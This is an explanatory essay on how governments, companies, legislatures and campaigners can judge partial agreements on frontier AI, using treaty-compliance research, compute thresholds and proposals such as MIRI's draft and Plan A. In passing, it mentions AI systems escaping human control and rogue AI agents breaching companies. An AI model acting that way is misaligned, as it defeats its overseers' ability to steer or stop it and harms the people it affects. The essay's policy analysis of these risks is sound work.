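# How to judge a partial agreement on frontier AI

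## What makes an agreement partial, and who has to judge it

Governments and AI companies have started to make agreements about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the work of building them. Most of these agreements cover testing, audits and crisis communication, and few limit what anyone may build. Many researchers think this is too little. An agreement is partial if it falls short of what the person judging it considers necessary, and that person still has to decide what to do with it.

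Suppose a rival power offers a government a pact that only requires each side to warn the other when one of its AI systems gets out of control and could do serious harm across the border. Neither side has to slow or limit development. Should the government sign? In September 2026 the United States and China made a similar agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, and President Trump said as the summit closed that his country is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

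The historical case for signing is decent. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes such channels as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental war. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit any weapons, but the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures are also easy to drop. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement.

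The duty to warn also requires more than it seems to. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system obliging its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one must warn the other.

On these facts the government should probably sign. It gives up very little, and it gains a way to tell the other side that an intrusion was an accident. Most of what could reverse this answer is outside the agreement's text, especially whether a stronger pact was within reach and whether this one would take its place.

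### Frontier AI and compute

The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted in May 2024, used a relative definition of frontier AI. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), the term covered highly capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The models that met this test in 2024 would fail it now, so an agreement on "frontier AI" covers different systems each year without anyone amending it. This keeps the text current but leaves room to argue about whether it covers a given model.

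Negotiators who want a firmer line usually base it on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found two main reasons for this choice. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. Compute also comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect, count and withhold it.

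Compute thresholds for regulating AI training differ by a factor of up to 100,000. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" class if they were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds: Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Two texts that both "regulate large training runs" may therefore cover very different sets of training runs.

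A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a ceiling on training compute would not pause development even if it were below what developers commonly use today, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A hard compute cap is therefore only a partial measure for someone who wants development to halt.

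### What each form of agreement binds

A treaty binds states under international law, which also governs how they may leave it. Finke sets out the relevant articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). A state may leave as the treaty's text allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, a state generally has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke guesses that such a change in AI would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced systems than the members have.

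None of this gives the agreement an enforcer. Finke expects that, unless members can shut off one another's AI infrastructure, great powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

A binding treaty can also impose few specific duties. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. A framework convention states general duties first and leaves the specifics to later protocols. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), this one contains no duty directed at general-purpose models. The eight jurisdictions in the paper's sample that negotiated or signed it therefore took on no such duty.

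A political declaration records what governments intend but creates no legal obligation. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A government that lets such a plan lapse faces embarrassment at most.

Companies mostly make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The early record is poor. Four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their systems to testing before release, but three had yet to provide access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Still, the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable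 conduct, including for companies that never signed. Its example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026.

In a pact between companies, the members make promises to one another, and each can make its own restraint conditional on the others'. One example in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is "coordinated pausing", which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under this scheme, whether developers may continue with a model depends partly on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A pact between companies binds only its members, and only as far as they are willing to enforce it on each other.

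### Five ways of falling short

Whether an agreement is partial depends on what its judge would call complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of the more demanding standards. It is a full draft text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for stopping anyone from building AI far beyond human ability. In its commentary, the institute says it expects different agreements to cover different parts of the draft in practice. So even a judge who accepts the draft as the standard would see it adopted in pieces, and would consider each piece partial on its own.

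An agreement can fall short in scope, the range of activities it covers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI, which continues as before (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

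Membership is a separate matter. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, but China did not. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text.

An agreement with the right activities and the right members may still demand too little of them. At the Seoul summit, sixteen firms promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, as The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. On paper, that is far stricter than anything in the Council of Europe's treaty. But the firms left the thresholds to be defined later, and Tech Monitor noted that they had not agreed on a common, precise definition. A firm can therefore keep the promise whatever it builds, by setting its own threshold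 high enough.

Verification, how parties check that the others comply, can be missing or loose. Under the White House Accord, each company works with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common auditor or testing method.

Readers of an agreement's text most easily miss shortfalls in its duration. Finke warns that a compute cap with a fixed term gives developers who expect it to lapse a reason to spend its last years preparing for a surge. An exit clause can shorten an agreement just as much. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long and members need time to stay ahead of an outsider who starts one. The reasoning is sound, but a nominally permanent cap would then guarantee each member only four months of the others' restraint.

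### Who is judging

A negotiating government can still change the text. It can ask for more, trade one clause for another, or walk away, but if it walks away it must accept whatever its rivals do without a pact. It may not be able to get a better offer. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reported. Both are informed opinions about politics, and politics can change faster than treaties do.

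A government's position in the AI race also affects how it judges an agreement, though the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Finke assumes the US leads China by about seven months, while Trump claims at least a year. Trump treats the lead as a reason to refuse any slowdown, but Chan thinks Trump's confidence in it is what gives him leeway to approve talks at all.

A company usually has to choose between signing and staying out. If it signs a strict text that its rivals ignore, it loses ground to them. If it stays out, it has no say in the standards the members write, and in Arnold & Porter's view it may face those standards later anyway. The easiest course is often to sign and do the minimum, so a long list of corporate signatures is weak evidence of a text's quality.

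A legislature votes on whether to ratify an agreement, or give the state's final consent, after the bargaining is over. It can approve, reject, or approve with reservations that narrow what the state accepts, but it cannot rewrite the deal unless the government reopens negotiations. Rejection at this stage does serious damage, because foreign partners learn that they cannot rely on the government's signature. But a legislature can repair some gaps by itself. For example, it can pass an ordinary national law to create the domestic reporting system that the warning pact would need.

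A campaign group's endorsement of an agreement binds nobody. The group may lose access to officials if it refuses to endorse, but if it does endorse, it may lose the standing to say two years later that the agreement was too weak. Because the agreement will usually go ahead anyway, the group can hold out for more with less risk than a government, which might end up with no agreement if it did the same. So a minister can be right to sign an agreement even when a campaigner is right to criticise it.

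### Which danger the agreement is for

Agreements on frontier AI are meant to reduce four main dangers, and the same agreement can do well on one and badly on another. Loss of control means that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system; some of the experts whom Scholefield and colleagues cite believe this could end in human extinction. Misuse means that someone uses a system for cyberattacks or to make biological or chemical weapons. Racing means that states or companies neglect safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. Conflict means wars that AI helps to start, for instance when one state mistakes a runaway AI agent in its infrastructure for a deliberate attack by another. The warning pact is useful against conflict because it lets the country where the agent came from explain quickly what happened. It helps less with loss of control, because the warning goes out only after a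 system has escaped control. It helps with misuse only if the culprit's own government finds out and reports it, and it does nothing against racing. A judge who fears an accidental war should therefore rate the pact much higher than one who fears racing.

### The questions, in order

Judging a partial agreement involves six questions. They start with the agreement's text and move on to its context, and the later questions depend on the earlier ones. For example, nobody can say what would be lost by refusing an agreement without knowing what it would have changed.

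1. What would the parties do differently under the agreement from what they would do without it? (This distance is the agreement's depth.)
2. How far would that still be from what the danger requires?
3. Which activities and which parties does the agreement leave out, and would the restricted work move there?
4. If a party cheated, would the others find out while they could still respond?
5. Does the agreement make a stronger one more likely, or does it take the stronger one's place?
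6. What would follow from refusal: a better offer, the same offer later, or no agreement at all?

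## Comparing the offer with what would happen without it

To answer the first question, a judge has to compare what the parties would do under the agreement with what they would do without it, which is the baseline. Only conduct beyond the baseline counts in the agreement's favour.

Suppose every frontier developer already lets outside testers examine a new model for 30 days before release. A pact that requires 30 days would then add nothing, even if every company kept it. If a pact required 90 days, and a third of the companies kept it while the rest stayed at 30, the average would rise to 50 days. That pact would add an average of 20 days of testing even though most companies broke it.

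These results depend on the companies staying at 30 days without a pact, and other assumptions give different results. The table shows the average number of days each pact would add if a company that breaks a pact does what it would have done without one.

| What companies would do without a pact | 30-day pact that all keep | 90-day pact that a third keep |
|---|---|---|
| All stay at 30 days | 0 | 20 |
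| Competition pushes all down to 10 days | 20 | about 27 |
| A new law moves all up to 60 days | 0 | 10 |
| The third that keep the 90-day pact planned 90 days anyway | 0 | 0 |

The second row is easy to overlook, but a promise to carry on as before is valuable if the parties were about to stop. People are more often misled by the last row, because companies that already meet a standard are the most likely to sign up to it.

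### Why a good compliance record can mean little

In the early 1990s several scholars argued that states keep most of their treaties, and that punishment has little to do with it. They thought treaties mainly need good management, such as clear wording, technical help and ways of settling disputes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply, but not that this shows punishment matters little. States choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so most treaties require only modest changes from what the members would have done anyway. A state that gains almost nothing by cheating will comply without any threat.

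Their analogy is a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have been cut by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that kept its music budget. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

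Depth corrects for how difficult the agreed piece is. In principle, Downs and colleagues would like to know how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures. Because that is hard to identify, they instead measure the distance between what the treaty requires and the baseline, meaning what the parties would have done without it. As a rough estimate of the baseline, they suggest using either the parties' conduct at the time of signing or a projection of the trend in the years before. What a treaty requires may differ from what it achieves. The invented 90-day pact, for example, has a required depth of 60 days and an achieved depth of 20.

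By this measure, some famous treaties look shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, and its limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build. For the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

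A well-kept treaty is not always shallow. An international convention of the 1970s required oil tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Ports could bar or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Under the earlier rules, which only limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit.

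Downs and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two states that cut tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. So a good record under a shallow agreement is poor evidence that the parties would keep a deep one. Companies that reliably allow 30 days of testing, which they wanted to do anyway, may behave differently when the rule requires 90 and a rival is about to release.

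A serious agreement can also have a poor compliance record. Downs and colleagues report that arms control scholars consider the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s both the most ambitious agreement in their field and the most violated. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000. Someone who counted only violations would rank this treaty below SALT.

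### What the managerial school can answer

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out the position that the critique attacks. It came out three years before the critique but already contains most of a reply. It first argues that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to combine those facts into one measure. The article therefore treats a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and defends it as useful to people who draft and run treaties.

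Their second point is that negotiating can change a government's view of its own interests, as its ministries argue for months over what it should want and other governments and outside groups join in. If so, the government's conduct on the day of signing already reflects part of the treaty's effect, and anyone who uses that day as the baseline gives the treaty too little credit.

Signing also changes how the other side responds to later conduct. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, a new Soviet system would have led to a limited American countermeasure, but building the same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

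The second and third points are plausible, but a defender could use them to excuse almost any agreement by crediting the talks with every improvement made during them. Testing that claim requires a comparison with parties that did not sign.

### Do treaties change their members or select them?

The best-known test concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as a company's payment to a foreign supplier. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other states to impose such restrictions.

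Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, and found that signing had a much smaller effect. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged members to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions, so the reform tended to come first. Comparing signatories with other states therefore mixes the effect of signing with differences that existed beforehand.

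To separate the two effects, she modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict together, allowing for unmeasured causes of both, which might include a government's belief in open markets. She found that the unmeasured factors that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict, with a correlation of about −0.53. In an ordinary regression, their influence would appear as an effect of the treaty. After this correction, signing made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions. From the second year, signing had almost no effect.

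Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can constrain its members even though mostly governments that intend to comply will sign, because signing makes it harder for them to go back on the commitment. They added that reform before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if a government reforms first to be sure it can keep its promise.

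They also objected to the statistics. They found that much of the fall from 27 to 13 points came from technical choices unrelated to selection, above all how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. In their own test, they paired signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in income, trade and openness to foreign capital. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and 24.2 points in the next. Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the same year includes zero, and the one for the next year runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points. They also acknowledge that pairing cannot remove differences that nobody measured.

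Both sides find some restraint at the start, and both accept that signatories differ from other states. They disagree about how large the restraint is and how long it lasts. Evidence from one clause in one monetary treaty cannot settle that for AI, but it does rule out the simplest way of judging a pact, which is to credit it with the whole difference between those who signed and those who did not. A tally of how well companies kept their 2023 commitments to the White House has a similar weakness if it leaves out what they would have done anyway.

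An agreement can be useful even if it only selects members that would have behaved well anyway. Von Stein suggests that accepting Article VIII helped markets identify the governments that meant to stay open, because doing so took real effort. An AI pact could likewise help customers and governments identify careful developers, even if it changed no one's conduct, but only if its entry conditions were demanding.

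### Estimating the baseline for AI

A judge can estimate what companies would do without the agreement by comparing their published policies on testing, security and release with what they did for their last few models. If policy and practice agree, they give a reasonable first estimate, but practice is the better guide if they differ. Either can change at short notice, because a company can rewrite its own policy or a government can step in.

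Britain's experience shows how quickly that can happen. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute pending an American review. By October the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then confirmed that testing of the latest models was under way but warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

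A binding promise of access would have seemed worth almost nothing to Britain in a month when companies were sharing their models freely, but valuable in September. A sensible estimate averages over both kinds of month, and much of the value lies in protection against months when access is harder to get.

A law in force also belongs in the baseline for every company it covers, with a discount for expected violations. A scheduled law counts from its starting date, with a further discount for the chance that legislators delay or repeal it. Suppose the 90-day pact would run for four years, and a law requiring 60 days has a two-in-three chance of taking effect after the first year. The baseline is the current 30 days in year one and an expected 50 in each of the other three, for an average of 45. If every company kept the pact, it would add an average of 45 days, compared with 60 if the baseline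 were current practice alone. If only a third of companies kept it, it would add an average of 15.

Commercial incentives help predict what developers would do without an agreement. A developer already has reason to look for security flaws before customers find them, so some testing would happen anyway. It has much less reason to hold back a finished model for an extra two months while a competitor takes its customers. An agreement therefore probably adds more when it covers delays that lose customers than when it covers checks that companies would pay for anyway. Anyone judging the agreement should also ask who benefits from a precaution, because if an accident would mostly hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders, the company's own interest will lead it to protect them too little.

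Some of the baseline is not public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026. It had still not released the text the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An outsider judging a later pact on security testing therefore cannot tell how much of it companies had already accepted, and can only give a range for how much the pact adds. The government offering the pact could narrow that range by publishing the framework.

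### Why the baseline moves

The August framework came weeks after rogue AI agents breached several companies. Incidents like these can lead companies and governments to tighten their practices even if no one is negotiating. A pact signed soon afterwards will then seem to have caused all of the improvement, when part of it would have happened anyway.

New domestic rules also reduce the credit an agreement deserves. In October 2026, a new AI task force set up by Trump said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times. Before then, a pact with a rival to share warnings would have deserved credit for making the US government collect such reports. If the task force's demand becomes an enforceable rule, the pact should be credited only with what it adds on the rival's side and in communication between the two governments.

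The baseline can also fall. As fear fades after an incident and competition returns, a company may quietly shorten its tests. An agreement made when concern is highest may then add little in its first year and much more in its third. But it must hold under pressure to do so, which is what the two sides dispute about Article VIII.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty is an extreme case of a moving baseline. It cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, which looks deep compared with either Soviet stockpiles or the trend in Soviet production. Downs and colleagues hesitated to call it deep because both figures reflected a political system that had since disappeared.

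One remedy is to calculate depth from two dates. Suppose companies allowed 10 days of testing when talks began and 30 when they signed a pact requiring 30. The pact adds 20 days if measured from the start of the talks, but nothing if measured from the signing. Its real effect is probably somewhere between, and companies outside the talks can help to estimate it. If similar outsiders went from 10 days to 25 over the same period, about 15 of the 20 days would probably have come without the pact, which leaves 5 that it added. The pact deserves more credit if the outsiders were copying its members. Whoever is judging the pact should write the estimate down before the text is final, since both sides will have reasons to adjust it afterwards.

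### Safer, or ahead of a rival?

So far, a gain has meant more safety than there would be without the agreement. Some people judging an agreement care more about whether it improves their position against a rival. Theorists of international relations call the first an absolute gain and the second a relative gain.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposed a strict version of the relative test in *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question*, published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The question is whether a deal strengthens or weakens China's "national power industries", especially relative to the United States. These are the advanced, internationally traded industries that economic strength, military capability and geopolitical influence depend on. ITIF argues that competition in them is win-lose, because when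 Chinese firms gain market share, American and allied firms lose scale, skills and control of supply chains, and may not get them back.

This argument is serious when applied to trade. If Washington relaxed its technology controls in return for soybean purchases, both countries could gain that year, and the United States could still be weaker a decade later. An absolute measure covering only the first year would miss that loss.

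Asking only whether a pact strengthens Chinese industry is a poor test when both sides face the same kind of accident. Suppose the United States and China each have a 10 percent chance of an AI accident that would do 100 units of damage at home, and shared warnings would cut both chances to 6 percent. Each side's expected loss falls from 10 units to 6, and the gap between them does not change. But the pact spares Chinese firms some accidents, so the test would count that benefit against the pact. If the United States rejected the pact for that reason, it would give up a gain of 4 units to deny China the same gain.

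A judge who cares about both kinds of gain can put them in one sum:

value = own gain − *w* × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here *w* is the weight the judge gives to a one-unit change in the gap. When the gains are equal, the second term is zero, and the pact is worth 4 to the United States whatever *w* is. If China gained 6 and the United States 4, the value would be 4 − 2*w*, so the pact would still be worth having unless the judge cared more than twice as much about the gap as about the country's own safety. If an accident in either country also caused the other a loss of 50 units, the original pact would be worth 6 units to each side, because each would also gain from the other's lower risk.

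ITIF limits its test to trade and "techno-economic" deals, and the accident case is a reason not to extend it to safety pacts as a whole. But parts of a safety pact can shift the balance of power. If only American companies kept the 90-day pact, each of their releases would come 60 days later than under the 30-day practice. That delay is more than a quarter of the seven-month lead that Finke assumes. Shared test results could also reveal how a model works.

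AI was on the agenda in Beijing alongside tariffs and technology restrictions, so a government may well be offered a safety clause and a trade concession in one package. It should value them separately. Suppose shared warnings are worth 6 units to the United States, but it would lose 8 by granting the relief from chip controls that China wants in return. The package would leave the United States 2 units worse off, so Washington should try to get the safety clause on its own.

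## Comparing the offer with the ideal

A pact can improve on the baseline and still fall far short of what the danger requires. To see how far, a judge needs an idea of what a sufficient agreement would contain. An offer that includes four of the ideal text's ten provisions is 40 percent of the way to safety only if each provision reduces the danger equally and independently of the others. In practice, a limit on computing power may do little without a limit on research, and a temporary halt can do harm if developers stockpile chips while they wait.

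### Two proposals that can serve as the ideal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its authors define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is low, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute to train. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

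To check the limits, member states would locate the world's AI chips through supply records, intelligence work, power consumption and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips. To police the research ban, states would interview researchers. The proposal describes this as feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

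The restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. One condition the authors suggest for lifting them is years of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. They concede that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments could also abuse the monitoring system, though the authors think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

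The nonprofit AI Futures Project published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. It has six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The announcement, *AI 2040*, recommends it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the plan's scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo described four principles for a deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would prohibit "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Developers would publish what happens in their training data centres, including their methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several countries would be free to catch up with the leaders. Finally, if the deal broke down, the parties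 would destroy the computing power they had added since it began. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two might build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland.

Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would check each other's compliance by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, finding an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and moving them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level would work on alignment under heavy guard, and the pause could continue indefinitely if they failed.

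Plan A acknowledges its drawbacks. It predicts that only 8 percent of Americans will have paid work by 2036–37, with a public dividend replacing wages. It puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists essential verification systems that do not yet exist. He adds that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's initial declarations.

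Both proposals put the United States and China in charge and rely on counting chips, but some clauses would bring an offer closer to one and further from the other. A duty to publish training methods is central to Plan A, but under the MIRI draft it would spread knowledge that the research ban is meant to contain. A clause extending a halt to 30 years would also suit one proposal better than the other. The MIRI draft calls for a halt that can last as long as necessary, while Astral Codex Ten warns that a deal held for decades would probably collapse, as arms control treaties have. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, however, one of Plan A's authors wrote that a complete shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

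Anyone judging a partial agreement should state which ideal they are comparing it with before they score it. Otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever ideal the offer resembles.

### Why a step towards the best outcome can make things worse

Economists have a standard example of a partial reform that backfires. Suppose one company makes all of a country's supply of a chemical. A ton costs $20 to make, and when *Q* tons are on sale, buyers will pay $(100 − *Q*) for each. The company earns most by selling 40 tons at $60. If competitors entered the market, the price would fall to $20 and sales would rise to 80 tons. Each ton also does *D* dollars of damage to a river. The net benefit to the country is what the chemical is worth to buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage:

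net benefit = (80 − *D*) × *Q* − *Q*²/2

The best outcome requires both competition and a pollution charge equal to the damage. The table shows what happens with one, both or neither.

| Policy | Net benefit if damage is $10 a ton | Net benefit if damage is $50 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution charge | $2,000 | $400 |
| Competition, no pollution charge | $2,400 | −$800 |
| Competition and a pollution charge | $2,450 | $450 |

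Now suppose parliament will never pass the charge. Breaking up the monopoly would still meet one of the two conditions for the best outcome, but it would also increase pollution, because the monopoly was holding down pollution by holding down sales. The breakup helps if the damage is $10, makes no difference overall at $20, and turns a modest gain into a large loss at $50.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general account of such cases, the theory of second best. If something prevents one condition of the best outcome from holding, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them may make things worse. Breaking up the monopoly was a good idea in one column of the table and a bad idea in the other, and the theory alone is not enough to determine which column describes the world. Someone who cites it against a partial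 agreement therefore has to name the interaction that does the harm and show that the harm is large enough to outweigh the agreement's benefits.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the parties followed only the first three principles of Plan A, they would slow AI research while the world's stock of chips kept growing. If the deal then broke down, he said, they would race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without a deal. The fourth principle is meant to prevent this. His figures are plausible. 80,000 Hours links to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows about elevenfold in two years and more than a hundredfold in four.

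Whether this makes the pause harmful depends on how likely it is to collapse. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent without a deal, 15 percent if a pause holds and 40 percent if it collapses into a faster race. If *p* is the chance of collapse, the risk under the deal is 15 + 25*p* percent. The pause therefore lowers the risk if *p* is below 60 percent and raises it if *p* is higher. If the parties could reliably destroy the new chips, a collapse would return the risk to about 30 percent, and the pause could no longer do harm in this way.

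The example also shows that if an agreement lacks one part of the ideal, its other parts may need to differ from the ideal too. With the destruction clause, a four-year pause might be better than a two-year one. Without it, the shorter pause could be safer, because each extra year adds to the stock of chips and gives the deal more time to fail.

A missing provision often weakens an agreement without making it harmful. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose governments adopted the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but left out its ban on research. At that rate, after four years a developer could stay within the ceiling and reach a level of ability that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The ceiling would by then be much less effective, but it would still have slowed development. An objector who points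 to this gap would need a further argument to show that the offer is worse than no agreement.

### Three shapes of benefit

Suppose a judge scores the full ideal at 100 and no agreement at 0. If an offer has 40 percent of the ideal's strength, its score depends on how safety grows as strength increases.

The benefit of an agreement might be proportional to its strength, so each added point brings the same gain. The agreement might instead achieve nothing until its strength reaches a threshold, set here at 70 percent, and then deliver the full benefit. Or a half-strength agreement might be worse than none. In the version of this case used here, the score falls to −10 at 40 percent strength and then climbs steadily to 100.

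| Strength of the offer | Proportional | Threshold at 70 percent | Harmful in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20 | 0 | −5 |
| **40 percent** | **40** | **0** | **−10** |
| 60 percent | 60 | 0 | 27 |
| 80 percent | 80 | 100 | 63 |
| 100 percent | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The same offer therefore scores 40, 0 or −10 before subtracting its running costs. If inspections and lost business take off 5 points, a judge who believes in the threshold should reject it too.

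How the benefit changes with an agreement's strength also affects how hard to bargain. Raising the offer from 40 to 60 percent adds 20 points of benefit if benefit is proportional to strength, and about 37 if agreements of middling strength are harmful. It adds nothing if there is a threshold, because the whole benefit then comes from the next 20 points of strength. A negotiator who believes in a threshold should not give up much to win a concession that stops short of it.

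Few judges will be sure which shape is right, but they can average the offer's scores under each shape, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who gives the proportional shape a 50 percent chance, the threshold 30 percent and the harmful middle 20 percent would score the offer at 18. With these scores, the average turns negative only if the harmful shape is more than four times as likely as the proportional one. If the harm in the middle were −60 instead of −10, the harmful shape would only have to be more than about two-thirds as likely. The size of the harm matters as much as its probability, and people who warn of backfiring rarely estimate either.

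#### What evidence would favour each shape

A proportional benefit is likely when the danger consists of many separate harms. If a developer finds and fixes a security flaw before release, that flaw can no longer hurt anyone, even if other developers test nothing. Evidence of this would be a fall in incidents roughly in step with the share of models that developers test.

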